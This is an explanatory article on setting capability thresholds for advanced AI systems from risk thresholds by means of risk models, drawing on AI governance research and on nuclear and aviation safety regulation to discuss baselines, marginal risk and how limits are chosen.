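# Setting AI capability thresholds from risk thresholds by means of risk models

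## What the method is and where it came from

Setting capability thresholds from risk thresholds is a method for deciding when an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs additional safeguards. A developer or regulator sets a limit on risk, models how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm, and works back to the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. A system that reaches that level may go ahead only with stronger safeguards. The method's proponents mainly have severe harms in mind, such as large cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems.

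The method starts from a mismatch between the capabilities developers can test and the harm people want to prevent. Testing capabilities is fairly easy. A developer can set an AI system a series of hacking exercises and count how many it solves, or ask it for help with a laboratory procedure and have biologists mark the answers. Whether a system that scores highly leads to harm depends on who gets access to it, what those people want, what other skills and materials they need, and how well their targets defend themselves. For this reason Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call capability scores "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". Looking at one capability at a time can also mislead. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that a capability may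 be worrying only in combination with another.

Risk is the quantity that matters, but it is much harder to estimate than capability. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives the main reasons: AI has little historical data on serious harm, it may fail in ways nobody has seen before, and its effects depend on complicated interactions between technology and society. The method tries to use both risk estimates, which are poor measurements of harm, and test scores, which are decent measurements but don't measure harm itself.

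### The terms

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. If two attacks are equally likely but one would kill ten people and the other ten thousand, the second poses the greater risk. Safety engineers use the word this way, and Touzet and colleagues trace this meaning to the international standards on product safety. In economics and finance, "risk" can mean variability, including gains, which isn't a useful definition for preventing disasters.

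A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as likelihood and severity of harm. One example is a rule that an AI system must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which additional safeguards become necessary, such as the ability to guide a person without specialist training through the production of a dangerous virus. A risk model connects the two by mapping the pathways from capabilities and other factors to harm, with or without numerical estimates.

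Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training a system to refuse dangerous requests, restricting who may use it, and protecting it against theft. Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a capability together with the safeguards adequate for it, but notes that other people mean the capability alone. It is clearer to use "capability threshold" for the level of capability alone and to treat the safeguards as what the developer must put in place once a system reaches it. The survey defines a "red line" as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

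A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the European Union's AI Act. Anyone with the training records can check it, but computation is only a rough measure of capability and an even less reliable measure of harm, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends using it at most as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look.

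### The three steps

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, set out the method in June 2024. First, the developer or regulator defines a risk threshold. It then develops risk models of how an AI system could cause the harm in question. Finally, it uses those models to identify the capabilities that would push the risk above the threshold if the system had no further safeguards. Each capability threshold comes with a set of safeguards, chosen so that the risk, as estimated with the risk models, stays below the risk threshold.

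Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator will not accept an AI system that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack killing at least 1,000 people by more than 1 in 1,000. In its risk model, 50 groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. Their combined chance is about 1 in 2,000 a year. If help from an AI system tripled each group's chance, the combined chance would rise to about 3 in 2,000, an increase of 1 in 1,000, which is the regulator's limit. The capability threshold is therefore the level of capability that would triple each group's chance of success.

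Suppose a developer builds a system that would multiply the chance by five. Without safeguards, it would add 4 in 2,000, twice the limit. The regulator could still accept it if safeguards kept at least half of the groups from getting its help, since the other half would then add no more than 1 in 1,000.

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on the easily overlooked claim that some capability a tester can recognise would triple anybody's chances. Most of the method's work is supporting claims of that kind.

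### Direct and indirect use

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish two ways of using a risk threshold. In direct use, the developer estimates the risk of each new system before release, taking its planned safeguards into account, and compares the estimate with the risk threshold. In indirect use, the developer uses the risk threshold earlier, to set its capability thresholds. At release, it compares test results with those capability thresholds, without needing a new risk estimate.

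For now, they recommend the indirect use, in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In their view, risk thresholds are more principled because they refer to the harm itself, but developers can check only capability thresholds with some reliability.

Setting a capability threshold still requires someone to estimate how much risk a given capability would add. A developer can make this estimate once, well before any launch, with time to bring in outside experts and debate the assumptions. But the estimate goes out of date. If the number of attackers doubles, or if hospitals and software firms improve their defences, a threshold based on last year's assumptions will be in the wrong place, and testing the AI system won't reveal the error. The Frontier Model Forum, which favours capability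 thresholds, concedes something similar when it warns that such thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

Experts mildly support the indirect use, in which risk thresholds are used to set capability thresholds. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts to take a survey, and 166 from government, business, universities and civil society responded. On a scale of agreement from −2 to 2, the statement that risk thresholds should inform release decisions scored 1.22, and the statement that they should be used to set capability thresholds scored 0.56. Respondents worried about the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23), which is the reason for preferring the indirect use, but they worried almost as much about the limits of capability tests (1.21). The survey measured only whether respondents saw each as a problem, not how big a problem,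 so the similar scores don't show that the two are equally unreliable. Still, the responses don't support treating capability testing as a solved problem that the rest of the method can rely on. Schuett, one of the survey's lead authors, also co-wrote the original proposal.

### Why start from risk at all

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give three arguments for starting from a risk threshold, even though a developer could more easily just list worrying capabilities.

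One argument for starting from a risk threshold is that it keeps attention on harm to society. A company that writes its list of capabilities from scratch may pick those that its tests happen to cover or that its own staff know about. If it has to start with a limit on harm, it must say who would get hurt, how badly, and by what route. This seems right, but most of the benefit comes from the risk model, which doesn't need numbers. Murray and colleagues themselves hold that building a risk model is worthwhile even before anyone quantifies it, because it shows the bottlenecks on the way to harm and where better tests would be most informative. The survey results are consistent with this: respondents agreed fairly strongly that capability thresholds should rest on threat models (1.05), which are risk models of deliberate attacks, and much less strongly that they should rest on risk thresholds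 (0.54). The case for adding a numerical limit therefore has to rest on the other two arguments.

Another argument for the method is consistency. If a developer has one capability threshold for hacking and another for biology, nobody can tell from the descriptions alone whether they are equally strict. The developer may be requiring costly protection against a small risk while tolerating a large one. Deriving both thresholds from limits on likelihood and severity makes them comparable, but the comparison is only as good as the estimates behind it. There are many cyberattacks to learn from and very few biological attacks, so two thresholds that look equally strict on paper could still offer quite different protection if the estimates for one domain are systematically too low.

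They also argue for fixing the limit before the results are known. A company that has spent a great deal on training a system has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, but if it has published a limit beforehand, outsiders can at least see when it moves the limit. A developer can still stay under a fixed limit by choosing favourable assumptions about attackers or defences when it estimates the risk. Experts in the survey agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds, and the score for this concern, 1.44, was among the highest for agreement. The indirect use helps with this problem, while the direct use can't. Once the developer has also published the capability threshold, a favourable assumption made at the last minute no longer changes the outcome, and the only remaining question is whether the system has the capability.

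Companies, which would have to apply the method, seem less persuaded by it. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.08, practically neutral, on the statement that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. They made up only about a fifth of the sample, so their average is a rough figure.

### The Seoul commitments and what followed

The proposal appeared a month after the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments created a need for it. Sixteen companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, signed the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the UK Government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced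 models and when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. If it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks. Further organisations had joined them by February of that year, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

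The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union took on a similar task in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from an AI system would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They gave the example of a system that could meaningfully help non-state groups to develop chemical or biological weapons. The statement does not explain how the thresholds and the capability definitions should inform each other, and the three-step procedure offers a way to connect them. When Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation in the summer and autumn of 2024, participants recommended Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's paper on the procedure, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, more often than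 any other publication.

Two groups have since done most to turn the outline into a usable procedure. In December 2025 SaferAI, a research organisation, published a six-step procedure by Murray and colleagues for quantitative risk models. It aims to produce statements of the form "if a model scores above X on this test, we can be 90% confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". Setting the damage in such a statement to the risk limit and solving for X gives a capability threshold. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their procedure suits harms that build up diffusely, such as disruption of the labour market. SaferAI has also considered using risk thresholds directly. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a limit before certifying the model for release.

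Researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, take a different technical approach, using Bayesian networks to work out when AI-assisted cyberattacks would cross a risk threshold. These networks are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. People from both groups took part in a workshop of 22 experts, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) used to compile a list of unsolved problems in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They see no consensus yet on good practice in AI risk modelling. They also find that most existing thresholds are still qualitative or refer only to capabilities, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (a significant improvement in what an attacker can do) that no one has tied to a number.

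Nuclear and aviation regulators have been deriving measurable limits from a risk limit for decades. To apply this method to AI, someone has to state the risk threshold, build the risk model, and estimate how capability changes each step on the way to harm. Published estimates for cyberattacks and biological attacks show what such numbers look like. Only then can developers or regulators choose the capability level that triggers safeguards. They also need to know how the estimates can be wrong and how to set a threshold when they can't trust them. These problems affect how much the method can improve on what developers and laws already do.

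## How nuclear and aviation regulators derive measurable limits from a risk limit

Nuclear and aviation regulators, like AI developers, want to prevent disasters that are too rare to count. So the regulators start from a limit on harm and derive limits on events that engineers can analyse part by part. Koessler and colleagues point out that most industries compare risk estimates directly with a risk threshold, but that US nuclear regulators use such thresholds indirectly.

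### From the risk of death to the risk of a damaged reactor

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that people living near a nuclear plant should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health". It specified this goal with two health objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other kinds of accident. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC reasoned that at this level people living nearby would have no special reason to worry about the plant, but it did not claim that any higher risk would be significant.

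The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (Nourbakhsh, 2025) gives the objectives as yearly risks of 5 in 10 million for early death and 2 in 1 million for cancer death. Inspectors could not check a plant against these numbers, because accidents at plants almost never kill anyone. Engineers therefore use a three-stage risk model to estimate how often an accident will damage the reactor core, how much radioactive material would then escape from the containment building, and how many people the release would kill.

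The NRC sets its working limits at the earlier stages. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year that severely damage the core, and the guideline is 1 in 10,000. Large early release frequency is the estimated frequency of major releases before people nearby can evacuate, and the guideline is 1 in 100,000. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) treats core damage frequency as a surrogate for the risk of cancer death and large early release frequency as a surrogate for the risk of early death.

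The table shows how the numbers fit together. The first and last rows follow from the NRC's figures by division.

| | Early death, within 1 mile | Cancer death, within 10 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from other causes | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Health objective (0.1% of that risk) | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 1 million |
| Surrogate event | Large early release | Core damage |
| Limit on the event, per reactor per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
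| Highest chance of death per event that still meets the objective | 5% | 2% |

The last row connects the release limit to the health objective, just as the claim that a certain AI capability would triple an attacker's chance of success connected capability to risk in the earlier example. If a large early release had a 20% chance of killing the average neighbour, a plant could meet the release limit and still violate the health objective. Ruling that out requires a model of how releases spread and whom they reach.

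The NRC's limit on large-scale fuel melts predates its health objectives. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the figure of 1 in 10,000 in 1980, and the Commission kept it as a useful benchmark in 1990. The limit on large early releases came closer to being derived from the health objectives. In 1997, NRC staff used existing plant risk assessments to estimate what release frequency would meet the objective for early deaths.

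In 1986 the Commission also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". In 1990 it believed that this figure was within a factor of ten of the health objectives. By 1993 its staff had concluded that any workable definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives, and the Commission abandoned the effort. The advisory committee had warned that a subsidiary limit must not be so strict that it amounts to a new policy. The Commission had chosen a round number because it seemed right, and it took seven years of analysis to establish how far that number was from the objectives. A developer who picks a capability threshold by intuition can make the same mistake, and the threshold could just as easily be too lax.

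A surrogate also omits whatever the risk limit omits. The health objectives cover deaths but not contaminated land, which the NRC's staff called a major societal impact of the Chernobyl accident. In 2000, the staff advised against a numerical goal for contamination because the tools for estimating it were too weak. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Commission again decided not to develop one.

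The NRC does not base decisions on these numbers alone. In 1990 the Commission held that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It uses the safety goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. When a plant's owner proposes a change to its design or operation, the NRC accepts only small increases in risk. The owner must also preserve safety margins and several layers of protection, and monitor the effects of the change. The NRC says it chose this restrictive policy because of the uncertainties, and because new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

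### How far people trusted the early reactor models

The NRC published the first such risk model, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Jackson and colleagues recount that it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, which break an accident down into component failures and sequences of events. Until then, engineers had no method for quantifying the safety of the most common type of reactor. They relied on cautious assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents, and nobody had calculated the remaining risk.

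In 1978 an NRC review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but judged that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the estimated accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC stated that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Both major investigations of the accident recommended using the method more widely alongside traditional safety analysis, according to the NRC's 1995 policy statement. In 1991 the NRC published a new study of five plants, using improved techniques, which it later described as a turning point. By 1995 most operators had done risk assessments of their own plants, though of varying quality, and the NRC called for wider use of the method in all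 its regulatory work.

Confidence in the method was always qualified. In 1987 the advisory committee warned that the data were patchy and might not apply, that some of the physics was poorly understood, and that the analyses would inevitably be incomplete. It still thought the models would make decisions by the NRC and the industry more consistent. After Fukushima, people again asked whether such models were needed, since there was now experience of real accidents to learn from. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote a report for the NRC to answer that question.

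The general policy of using risk models came twenty years after the first study. During that time the nuclear industry kept the study's method of breaking an accident into its parts, even though the Commission had rejected the study's overall risk estimate. AI risk models are at a similarly early stage, which is a reason to give more weight to their structure than to the total risk they estimate.

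### One in a billion flight hours

In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is a failure or combination of failures that would kill many people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each one to have an average probability of at most about 1 in a billion per flight hour. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to the British authority that certified Concorde.

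In the 1960s the authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10% of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, as opposed to other causes, so accidents of that kind should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Proving this for all hazards taken together would have been impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

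10<sup>−6</sup> × 10% ÷ 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour

Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in an aviation magazine, puts the accident rate in the 1970s at about four per million hours, or four per 10 million for accidents attributed to systems. It explains that the target of one per 10 million for systems was meant to improve on that record. This would be a fourfold improvement, whereas in the FAA's account the same target holds safety at its existing level.

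Both the 10% and the 100 were rough guesses. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA defends the figure by its results rather than by these inputs. It has kept the values unchanged since Concorde because aircraft designed under them, together with its other rules, have had an acceptable safety record over millions of hours of flying.

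No manufacturer can test for a failure that happens once in a billion hours, since a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years. So engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft has two independent systems for the same job, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. Both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is a tenth of the limit. But if a leak in the bay that houses them disables both once in 10 million hours, the true rate is 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore requires manufacturers to look for common causes, and it does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability. Nor does it accept a calculation that meets the limit as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

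The FAA also leaves much out of the calculation. It considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by pilots or maintenance workers, so it asks whether the tasks are reasonable and has specialists check them. It exempts some evacuation equipment because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can follow a controlled development process, which must be more rigorous if a malfunction would have worse effects.

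### What AI has and what it lacks

Reactors and aircraft are bounded systems, so engineers can list their parts, work out how each can fail, and trace the consequences. Jackson and colleagues consider this the crucial difference from advanced AI, which has general-purpose capabilities and operates in open-ended environments. Its reasoning is also opaque, and errors in its output can be hard to spot. Nobody could defend an assumption that an AI system has at most 100 ways of causing a catastrophe. The difference from reactors and aircraft is smaller when modelling a single risk scenario. For example, the steps of a cyberattack on a company are fairly well known, so a modeller can list them much as a reactor engineer lists the stages of an accident.

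AI developers have some of the data they need to derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold. Nuclear engineers also had little experience of severe accidents, as the NRC acknowledged when it set its safety goals in 1986. They estimated the probability of a severe accident by combining the rates of pump, valve and power failures, which happened often enough to count. AI developers can similarly test a system on separate steps of an attack. They know much less about how many people would attempt a biological attack, or how much more often those people would succeed with the system's help.

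Nuclear power offers no precedent for these questions about attackers. When the NRC set its trial goals in 1983, it left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. A more recent NRC project to model the risks of an entire plant also excludes terrorism and sabotage. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker looks for the weakest point in the defences and tries again after failing. Risk models for AI misuse have to quantify this behaviour, which the reactor models leave out. Accidents without a human attacker, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control, avoid this problem, but there is even less data on them.

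Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit requires a step that the NRC and the FAA did not need. Core damage frequency is already a probability, and it is one of the inputs to the probability of death. Because a capability score is not a probability, someone must first estimate how the score changes an attacker's chances of success.

Finally, nuclear and aviation regulators can examine the risk models that companies use. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and it now has guidance, based on professional engineering standards, for judging whether a plant's risk model is good enough. An aircraft manufacturer has to justify its assumptions and data to the FAA, and build in extra caution where it cannot validate them. Such oversight is only beginning in AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of the most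 advanced AI models calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define that term.

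## Stating the risk threshold

To derive a capability threshold, a developer or regulator first needs a risk limit precise enough to calculate with. Even the earlier example, a limit on how much an AI system may raise the chance of a biological attack, leaves open questions such as whether an attack abroad counts. The table breaks that limit into the parts that a risk threshold must specify.

| Part | Choice in the example | Effect of choosing differently |
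|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Deaths | Counting injuries or economic damage would bring in more events |
| Severity | At least 1,000 | A limit of 100 would bring in smaller and more frequent attacks |
| Likelihood | An increase of 1 in 1,000 | A smaller number is stricter |
| Period | One year | The same number over ten years would be about ten times as strict |
| Territory | Not stated | A worldwide limit is stricter than a national one with the same number |
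| Causes | Biological attacks | Including laboratory accidents would leave less room for attacks |
| Baseline | The world without AI | Comparing with rival AI systems would usually show a smaller increase |

The type of harm affects how much risk people will accept. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people may tolerate quite different levels of risk if the limit refers to quality of life rather than lives lost. Money is an awkward way to compare harm between countries, because damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe for a poor one. Raman and colleagues suggest grading each kind of harm on a scale of severity, with levels such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths.

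### One expected value or several pairs

A regulator can state the limit as a single expected value. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring and regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm from a system's behaviour over a stated period. An analyst calculates this by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its harm and adding the results. A 1 in 10 chance of killing 10 people and a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people both come to one expected death, so a limit on expected deaths treats them alike.

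Many people would consider the larger disaster worse, and a regulator who agrees can instead set a maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity. The US Bureau of Reclamation plots such limits as a line on a graph for its dams, according to *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that collects limits from many industries. If the permitted likelihood falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, the expected number of deaths is the same at every point on the line. A steeper line sets a stricter limit on large disasters.

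Pairs are also easier to use for setting capability thresholds. The rarest and worst outcomes, which experts know least about, can dominate an expected value. If the 1 in a million chance above could be 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths could be 100 instead of 1, and this uncertainty outweighs everything else in the sum. With separate limits, the same uncertainty affects only the limit for million-death events.

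### Total risk and marginal risk

A limit on total risk covers the risk of a given harm from all sources, while a limit on marginal risk covers only the increase that an AI system causes. Developers can't always meet a limit on total risk. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a successful attack was about 1 in 2,000 before anyone used AI. If the regulator had capped the total at 1 in 5,000, every AI system would have exceeded the limit, including harmless ones.

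Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the permitted increase in percentage points rather than as a multiple of the existing risk. A rule that no system may double the risk would block one that raised the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, but allow one that raised it from 10% to 19%. The rule would also become laxer as the existing risk grew, since each new system could add more than the last.

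*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) argues that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because two situations can be compared even when nobody knows the probability of either. This is true of relative increases. A laboratory study might show that help from an AI system triples people's success rate, but converting that to percentage points still requires an estimate of the baseline. If the baseline in the earlier example were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the same tripling would use up only a tenth of the limit. Stating the increase in absolute terms is still right, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that marginal risk seemed to avoid.

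Murray and colleagues note that scenarios involving loss of control over an AI system have no baseline in the ordinary sense, since without AI there is nothing to lose control of. All of the risk is therefore marginal risk, unless other developers' systems count as part of the baseline.

### Which baseline

SaferAI's risk models use a baseline without AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, the baseline assumes that attackers make no significant use of AI, and the marginal risk is the risk added when they use it fully. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers, by contrast, compare their systems with different baselines, including human performance, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that their policies don't consistently specify whether the baseline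 already includes AI.

The choice matters most when a developer compares its system with its competitors'. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to such comparisons explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework contained a similar clause, but committed the company to stay more protective than the rival and ensure that the overall risk did not rise meaningfully.

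The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a toxin, refusing to explain it in a new model prevents little harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply and easily. It also warns that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, since users can later train the model further and weaken its protections.

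However, the argument assumes that attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt all three assumptions, especially the last, because models with different strengths can be more useful in combination. A company would also have to judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when it struggles to judge its own. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the damage whatever the first one does.

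Even if every company's assessment were correct, the total risk could keep rising. Suppose five companies release systems one after another, and each system adds 0.9 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an attack compared with the best system already available. All five meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, although together they add 4.5 in 1,000. If the baseline were fixed at no AI, the second system would fail, because it would bring the added risk to 1.8 in 1,000.

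Critics object to using marginal risk at all. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should naively be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is hardly reassuring. One respondent disputes the arithmetic by imagining three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The total risk is then 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would still be 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. But this example also shows the flaw in using competitors as the baseline, since each company appears to add less risk when its competitors are more dangerous.

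A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model once it is in circulation, and a limit measured from a world without AI would block later systems even if they add little to the existing risk. The risk in a world without AI also becomes harder to estimate each year, as attackers and defenders come to rely on AI. Raman and colleagues see some value in comparing a new model with others on the market, but reject this as the only comparison. They note that a developer can withdraw a closed model quickly, so its existence is a weak justification for releasing another.

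The fixed baseline seems better for setting capability thresholds because the threshold does not move when a competitor behaves badly. A regulator can then decide openly whether to make an exception for capabilities that are already irreversibly available.

### How scope changes strictness

How strict a risk threshold is depends on what it covers. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with US rocket launches. Regulators used to limit expected casualties among the public to 30 in a million per launch for each of three hazards (falling debris, toxic releases and blast). They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three hazards combined.

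The permitted total changed little, because the three old limits of 30 in a million together allowed 90 and the new single limit allows 100. The new rule does, however, let the total be divided among the hazards in any way. A launch with 80 in a million from debris and nothing from the other hazards would have failed under the old rule and passes under the new one. If the regulators had kept the number 30 and applied it to all three hazards together, they would have cut the permitted total by two thirds.

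A regulator who sets one limit for all AI-assisted biological attacks must also divide it among scenarios when analysts model the attacks one scenario at a time. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and there are ten scenarios, an equal split gives each a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the analysts have modelled only the four scenarios they understand best, they should reserve part of the overall limit for the other six. Raman and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, therefore advise stricter limits when an assessment covers fewer scenarios.

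A fixed split can also be stricter than the regulator intended. Suppose that help with laboratory work raises the risk in one scenario to its full share of the limit, while the risk in each of the other nine is at a tenth of its share. The total is then 19% of the limit, but the first scenario has already triggered safeguards. Analysts can avoid this by adding up the risks across scenarios and setting the capability threshold where the sum reaches the overall limit. This requires estimates for all scenarios at the same level of capability, which they may not have.

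*CENTRY* applies the idea inside a single system, with a "risk budget" that limits how much each component may contribute. Dividing a limit among companies is harder, because the right division depends on the kind of harm. Loss-of-control risks add up, and Williams and colleagues note that two models with a 1% chance each could double the probability. An industry-wide limit must then be split, and someone has to decide how much to reserve for companies that don't exist yet. For misuse, an attacker may need only one model, so ten equally capable and equally guarded models don't necessarily create ten times the risk. Giving each company a tenth of the limit would be too strict. It would be more sensible to measure each system against the no-AI baseline and allow it most of the limit, keeping some back for attackers who combine models.

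### Choosing the level

Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose a risk threshold's value: looking at the risks people already accept, copying limits from other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. These methods can give very different answers for AI.

The US nuclear regulator took the first approach when it used people's existing accident risk to set its limit on early deaths, 5 in 10 million per person a year. The same limit would be surprisingly lax for AI, because few people live within a mile of a reactor, but an AI system could endanger a whole country. In a country of 300 million people, the limit would allow 150 expected deaths a year, the same as a 15% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000. Putting up with a risk also isn't the same as accepting it, since people may be unable to avoid the risk or may not know about it.

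If a regulator applied the US launch limit of 1 in 10,000 expected casualties to each AI release, and a developer released one system a year, the yearly chance of a 1,000-death attack could be at most 1 in 10 million. This is more than a million times stricter than the figure derived from the nuclear objective, although both the launch limit and the nuclear objective come from respected regulators. The unit matters as much as the number, and the flight hour, which aviation uses for its limit of one in a billion, has no obvious equivalent in AI. If a regulator applied that limit to each conversation with a chatbot, and people held a billion conversations a day, it would permit about one catastrophe a day.

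Limits differ enormously even for the same kind of event, as Koessler and colleagues point out for events that kill 1,000 people. The UK's Health and Safety Executive considers an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its likelihood exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, that limit becomes 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, which becomes 100 times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths, gives 1 in a billion. Nuclear limits also vary by country. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a mirror of the LessWrong post, lists limits on large releases of radioactive material of 1 in 100,000 a year in the United States and 1 in 10 million in France and Russia.

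Cost-benefit analysis can set a threshold without borrowing a number from elsewhere, but it can justify risks that few people would accept. Suppose society values a life at $10 million and an AI system brings $1 billion a year in benefits. An attack that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion, so the benefits would outweigh the expected harm as long as the yearly chance of an attack was below 10%. The calculation also ignores that the people who die may not be the ones who benefit.

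Weighing benefits against risk is even more contentious when the risk is extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. The planner would also need to know the actual risk, and the estimates cited in the paper range from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to about 10% by 2100, for the philosopher Toby Ord. Raman and colleagues reject any such trade for intolerable risks and would weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* argues that people should accept a considerably lower probability of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing, since humanity gets no second chance.

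These differences show which choices need defending, though averaging them wouldn't give a correct answer. A regulator who proposes a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people should have to explain why the limit for AI should be a hundred times laxer than the scaled British one, or a million times laxer than the Dutch one.

### As low as reasonably practicable

People can take a limit to mean that any risk below it is fine. Many safety regulators therefore also require companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. The UK's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and it applies ALARP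 between the two.

For AI, this suggests more than one capability threshold for each kind of harm. A developer could start using cheap safeguards, such as filtering out dangerous requests, at the capability level where the risk stops being negligible. It would add expensive ones, such as restricting who may use the system, at the level where the risk would otherwise exceed the limit. ALARP also makes the exact limit less important, since a developer that sets it too high still has to take cheap precautions. But someone has to judge which safeguards are reasonable, and a company will tend to judge against expensive ones.

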